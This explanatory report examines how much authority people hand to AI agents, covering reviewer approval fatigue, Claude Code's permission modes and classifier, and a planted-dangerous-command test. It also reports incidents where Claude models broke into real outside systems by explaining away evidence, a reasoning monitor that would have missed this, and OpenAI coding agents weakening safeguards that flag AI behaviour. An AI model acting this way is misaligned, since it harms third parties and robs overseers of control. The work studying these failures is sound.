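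A better display may not make people more accurate when they check an AI agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. When people read a list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors with large effects. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

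Many users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, which some users chose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

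These figures are counts of failures, so they don't show what share of approvals are mistaken. A reviewer's approval rate doesn't show that share either. If 98% of an agent's changes are sound, a careful reviewer approves 98% of them. A reviewer who approves everything unread is also right 98% of the time but catches no faults.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between tasks, choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval, and tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less often over time. But disagreement may fall because the agent has improved. A principal could check whether reviewers still catch mistakes by planting faults in the changes they review. If a reviewer approves 12 of 20 changes with known faults, her miss rate is about 60%, however good the agent is.

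*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability. People get used to confirmation prompts and start approving actions without examining them. Microsoft has argued for sending reviewers only uncertain or high-impact actions. Fewer prompts should help people concentrate, but if the agent itself decides which actions are uncertain, reviewers never see the mistakes it is confident about.

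### What short experiments leave out

Most laboratory experiments test advice. According to *Choose Your Agent* (2026), only a small share of the more than 100 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis involved a structured handover of decision authority. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) points out that delegating a whole task is different, since the agent may also plan and carry out actions. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that longer autonomous runs give people fewer chances to intervene and make each later check more important.

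Participants also have little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice, and never told people whether they had been right. Only 10 studies included such feedback. When people received the AI's explanations without feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the estimate is too uncertain to exclude zero.

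None of those studies directly compared people with and without feedback. Fügener and colleagues later did so for delegation and found almost no difference. People delegated 12.4% of images with feedback and 12.0% without it. Feedback may help people learn what an AI's confidence means, as in the experiment with the dots, more than it helps them learn which images they will get wrong.

Laboratory stakes are also tiny. Every mistake in the photograph experiment cost the participant the same five cents. Rare disasters, which can be missing even from a long record, barely appear in such short sessions.

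These limits could distort the results in either direction. A doctor or engineer with training and personal responsibility may be more careful than someone labelling photographs for pay. She may also be tired, short of time and used to an agent that is nearly always right. Someone may also be trying to deceive her. Researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks that wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. An accuracy figure from a laboratory therefore can't determine who should hold authority over a hospital ward or a power grid.

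### Reliability or trustworthiness

When people lack a good record of how someone has done at a task, they often rely on that person's character instead. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that people should not do this with AI. They think people should treat AI as reliable or unreliable, but never as morally trustworthy. On their account, trusting someone means expecting them to do the right thing for the right reasons. Current AI systems can follow rules, but they don't understand moral norms as norms or feel bound by them.

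Dorsch and Deroy add that moral sensitivity wouldn't help even if an AI had it. Their example is a tool that scores reports of child mistreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Above a certain score an investigation is mandatory, and below it a human screener decides whether to investigate. The screener needs to know when the score is wrong. For example, it tends to rise as allegations accumulate, even when parents in a custody dispute report each other in retaliation. A morally sensitive tool might be no better at spotting this. Dorsch and Deroy would instead have the tool report how reliable each score is and explain why.

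Dorsch and Deroy think trust in a person's character can make up for a missing track record. You might let your partner give you a haircut even if they have never cut anyone's hair before, because you know they will be careful. Dorsch and Deroy think an AI trained on cases with known answers doesn't need this kind of trust, because its developers can measure its performance.

However, their proposal treats the F1 score, a standard summary of a classifier's errors on test data, as a measure of its confidence in a particular prediction. A system has one F1 score for the whole test, so the figure would be the same for every family. The screener needs a figure that is lower for the cases the tool gets wrong.

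One reply to Dorsch and Deroy is that reported scores always leave some gap, because new cases differ from the training data and somebody has to choose which scores to report. The gap is much wider for general-purpose AI systems, which take on tasks that nobody has tested them on. If an AI did respond to moral reasons, knowing this would give a principal some reassurance about those tasks.

The reply is right about the gap, but trust may be a poor way to fill it. Dorsch and Deroy define reliability to include success in relevant situations that haven't arisen, so they can agree that a test score is incomplete evidence of it. People are also bad at predicting how an AI will do in one task from how it did in another. In an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, described by He and colleagues, participants made such predictions well for people but poorly for language models. A principal who lets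 an agent migrate databases because it has been careful with code is making the same kind of prediction.

Baron holds that a good record can be enough to justify trusting a system even when nobody can explain how it reaches its decisions, while Fan thinks such opacity makes trust inappropriate. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. Even if Baron is right, the record has to cover the kind of decision the principal wants to hand over.

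## How authority is granted to AI systems in use

Much of the public record on delegation to AI agents comes from coding. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's developer interface, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who use these agents choose a setting for how far to trust them, and often loosen it as they gain experience.

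### Permission settings

A coding agent runs commands that do things like delete a file or upload a change. Its permission settings determine which commands need a person's approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers several such settings.

| Setting | What happens when the agent wants to run a command |
|---|---|
| Manual prompts | The user approves or refuses it |
| Allow rules | It runs if the user has permitted commands of that kind, and otherwise the user decides |
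| Sandbox | It runs in an isolated space, which limits the damage it can do |
| Auto mode | A separate program, called a classifier, lets it run or blocks it |
| Bypass | It runs |

Anthropic considers the sandbox safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability. It considers bypassing permissions unsafe in most situations. Auto mode is a compromise between the two. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

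The classifier looks for irreversible or destructive actions, and for actions that affect systems outside the user's own. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, for example, Claude tried to grant full administrative control of the account, and the classifier stopped it. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user may have to go back to approving commands by hand. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves.

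The classifier judges the command regardless of how confident the agent is, so it can block a command the agent is sure about or allow one the agent doubts. Auto mode therefore limits what the agent can do, much as a cap on server rentals would. This seems sensible while agents are so poor at estimating their own success.

### How much people hand over

Anthropic studied sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

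Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. This is plausible, but someone who approves every command has less need to interrupt, so experienced users may not be more watchful overall. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule to allow some commands. Many of these rules let any Python program run, which in practice permits almost anything.

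Users who received prompts approved 97% of them, but they rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work. A plan is probably easier to judge than a command, because users know what they want but may not know what a line of code will do. Some rejections must reflect a change of mind rather than a fault in the plan, but a principal who can ask people only a few questions will probably still learn more by asking about plans.

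### A test with planted commands

An approval rate of 97% might mean only that nearly all the commands were safe. To find out how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

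| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share stopped only from 89% to 89.6%, because they refused just 6 of the 116 commands (about 5%) that the classifier missed. A person who saw only the rare doubtful command might pay more attention, but the experiment didn't test that.

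Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor performance. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so they approved more than four-fifths even when they were fresh.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same test. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

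Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its models in auto mode. But attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permissions bypassed, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds.

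### When agents stop to ask

Agents also limit their own authority by asking questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but concedes that it may not stop at the right moments.

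In 35% of the cases where the agent stopped, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. These questions are mostly about what the user wants. In another 21% it needed diagnostic information or test results, in 12% it lacked a password or other access, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. None of these common reasons is doubt about its own reasoning, though such doubt may have prompted some of the requests for approval. Claude itself sorted the cases into these groups, so the percentages are approximate.

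Most mistakes by these agents can probably be undone. Anthropic estimates that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up only 0.8% of those taken through its developer interface. That is still roughly 8,000 actions in its sample of about a million.

### Granting authority by task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. From 1 August to 18 October, the agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of tasks for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks for writing the code that runs and serves models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

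These figures support context-specific delegation, but a 79% success rate doesn't by itself justify leaving an agent unchecked. If the alternative is a reviewer who is always right, an agent with that success rate should act alone only if a check costs more than 21% as much as a mistake. If the agent succeeds 25% of the time, a check must cost more than 75% as much as a mistake.

Suppose a mistake in either kind of work loses 10, a check loses 3, and the agents do 50 jobs of each kind. The total loss is 300 if the principal checks everything, 480 if they check nothing, and 255 if they check only the serving code. A principal who knew only the average success rate, 52%, would check everything. In practice the losses also differ between tasks, since a missed fault in a long training run could waste a lot of computing.

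A record of agents' success rates goes out of date quickly. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate of agents used by OpenAI's researchers rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI warns that the researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they have learned to give agents only suitable work, the higher rate doesn't apply to the work they still do themselves.

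A principal can also divide authority within a task. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) recounts a case from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline on its own, then asked an engineer whether to put the fix into use. The engineer made that decision, which had consequences for other people.

### Agents that explained away the evidence

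Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected.

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. The researchers replayed its run from various points with edited evidence. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but acted in much the same way, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

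Researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results from the original run one at a time, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence, but did it badly while pursuing the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify the model's actions. It also found recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

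Requiring an agent to stop when its confidence is low gives little protection against biased reasoning, because the bias raises the agent's confidence when the evidence is against continuing. Rescaling the agent's estimates wouldn't help much either, since the size of the error depends on what the agent is trying to do. If changing the evidence changes what an agent writes but not what it does, it isn't acting on its stated credence, so the theorems about delegation don't apply to it.

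The experiment with separate copies suggests a partial remedy: have a fresh copy of the model, which hasn't been given the task, assess the evidence. But the copy shouldn't rely on the first agent's account. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reads models' written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

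The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 was mainly mistaken about what it had permission to do. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It almost never questioned this assumption. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

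An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that it was using a replica of the internet. When it later realised its mistake, it stopped immediately. But in most replays it carried on, so its good behaviour that time may have been luck. An agent with doubts can hand a decision back only if somebody has given it a way to do so. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

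In July 2026, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said.

Four incidents are too few to show how common such behaviour is. Anthropic thinks it is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack, and found no attempt at concealment. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell what they would do in a real one.

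### Why a confident model should still accept oversight

A model may be unable to notice bias in its own reasoning, and the same could be true of bad values. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a statement of how the model should behave that the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, says that current models may have flawed values or mistaken views and that a model can be wrong about its own values. When aims conflict, Claude should therefore generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development. This priority comes ahead of Claude's broader ethical judgment, so it applies even when Claude is confident that it is right.

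Accepting oversight in this sense doesn't require complete obedience. An agent can decline to write some code because its principal is still free to write it herself, but turning off the logs would take a decision away from her. EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI report from October 2026 that two of the company's internal coding agents had already interfered in this way, by weakening safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

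The argument is strongest if models with good and bad values would be equally confident. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model's values are good. A model with good values would want to override people in one decision in a thousand, for a gain of 10 each time. A model with flawed values would want to override them in one decision in ten, for a loss of 100. If we learn only that the model wants to override people, the chance that its values are good falls to

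0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 8%.

Overriding people would then lose about 91 on average. The model's confidence doesn't change this figure, because a model would be confident whether its values were good or bad. With these payoffs, acting on its judgment would be worthwhile only if the chance that its values are good were above 100/110, or about 91%, and here it is 8%. To be that sure after learning that the model wants to override people, we would have to be about 99.9% sure beforehand. In the off-switch game, by contrast, an agent that becomes more confident has less reason to defer.

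The main objection is that deference forgoes benefits if the model's values are good. In the example, a good model that always accepts oversight misses a gain of 10 about once in a thousand decisions, or 10,000 in total over a million decisions. The loss would be far larger if people were about to make a catastrophic mistake that only the model had noticed. If overriding them would gain 10,000 instead of 10, a chance of about 1% that the model's values are good would be enough to justify it, so the model should act even at 8%.

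However, that calculation keeps the possible loss at 100. A model powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe could probably also cause one. If a flawed model would cause a loss of 10,000, the required chance rises to 50%, and 8% is again far too low. An attacker could also stage an emergency to persuade a good model to act.

The constitution's argument is convincing as long as nobody can verify a model's values to a high standard and people seldom make disastrous mistakes that only an AI could prevent. Better outside evidence about a model's values would weaken the argument, but the model's own assurance should count for very little. The argument also can't guarantee that a model will follow it, because a model with flawed values may not have learned to.

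### The dispute over handing decisions to superintelligent AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand over some decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give up authority to such systems, and in many cases should, rather than fight to keep it.

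They argue that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, keeping control from it becomes irrational or even unethical because of the harm that refusing would do. Similarly, they say people should drive much less if statistics show that automated cars are safer than human drivers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

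Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, replied, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, had already criticised what he calls a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

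Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei distinguishes letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it carry out tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said that giving AI more autonomy in such tasks is clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks.

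Although their language differs, all three leaders say people should keep authority over society's future. They disagree on whether people could surrender it or become unable to exercise it, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026). The figures from Claude Code show how people can lose real authority without anyone deciding to give it up, since the testers who approved dangerous commands had the formal power to refuse them.

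Amodei's distinction between governing and carrying out a task is useful, but some decisions involve both. An AI that decides which patients receive a scarce treatment is performing a medical task and also settling whose needs come first.

### Accountability, consent and reversibility

The comparison with driving is based on the premise that whoever decides best should decide. Some reasons for human authority would remain even if an AI made fewer mistakes.

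AI agents can't be held accountable in all the ways that people can. If a maintainer merges a change that destroys every booking, her employer can demand an explanation and dismiss her, and the customers may be able to claim compensation. An employer can withdraw an AI agent's permissions, but the agent can't compensate anyone. A manager can answer for her choice to delegate, so a person doesn't have to make every decision, but the manager needs enough time and information to exercise control. Someone who has to approve hundreds of prompts a day may take the blame for decisions she didn't really make.

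Consent matters because decisions affect people other than the principal. The maintainer may be entitled to risk her own code, but her customers never agreed to let an AI decide what happens to their bookings. Amodei appeals to a similar principle for society as a whole when he says that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) makes a deeper objection, that even optimistic visions of a future with very advanced AI leave little room for people to determine their own lives. More accurate AI decisions wouldn't answer this objection, because people still wouldn't be making the decisions themselves.

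People can consent to let someone else decide, as patients do before surgery, but a patient agrees to one operation and can refuse the next. A permanent transfer of authority would remove that choice and bind later generations who never agreed to it.

Reversibility is valuable even when an AI seems to be the better judge on present evidence. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an AI would do better than people by 1 unit a year and a 10% chance that it would do worse by 20. Giving it irrevocable authority for ten years has an expected value of 9 − 20 = −11. If people can learn after one year whether it does better or worse, and take back control if it does worse, the expected value is 9 − 2 = 7. The AI is therefore worth trying only if its authority can be revoked. In practice, this requires that people keep the skills to resume the work and that the AI does not resist.

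Even when these reasons apply, refusing to let an AI system decide can cause harm. Suppose human drivers cause ten deaths per billion kilometres and automated cars cause four. A country where cars travel 100 billion kilometres a year would then accept 600 extra deaths a year by requiring human drivers. The need for accountability and consent would hardly justify those deaths, because the manufacturer can be held accountable for the cars, voters can consent to their use, and regulators can withdraw a faulty model.

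Driving is an unusually favourable case for delegation, however. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, and a regulator can count them. If an AI decided how to distribute a country's income, people would disagree about what counted as a mistake, so no record of its mistakes could show that it was doing better than they would. They might also find it much harder to take back the power to decide, since the AI would control the resources they needed to do so.
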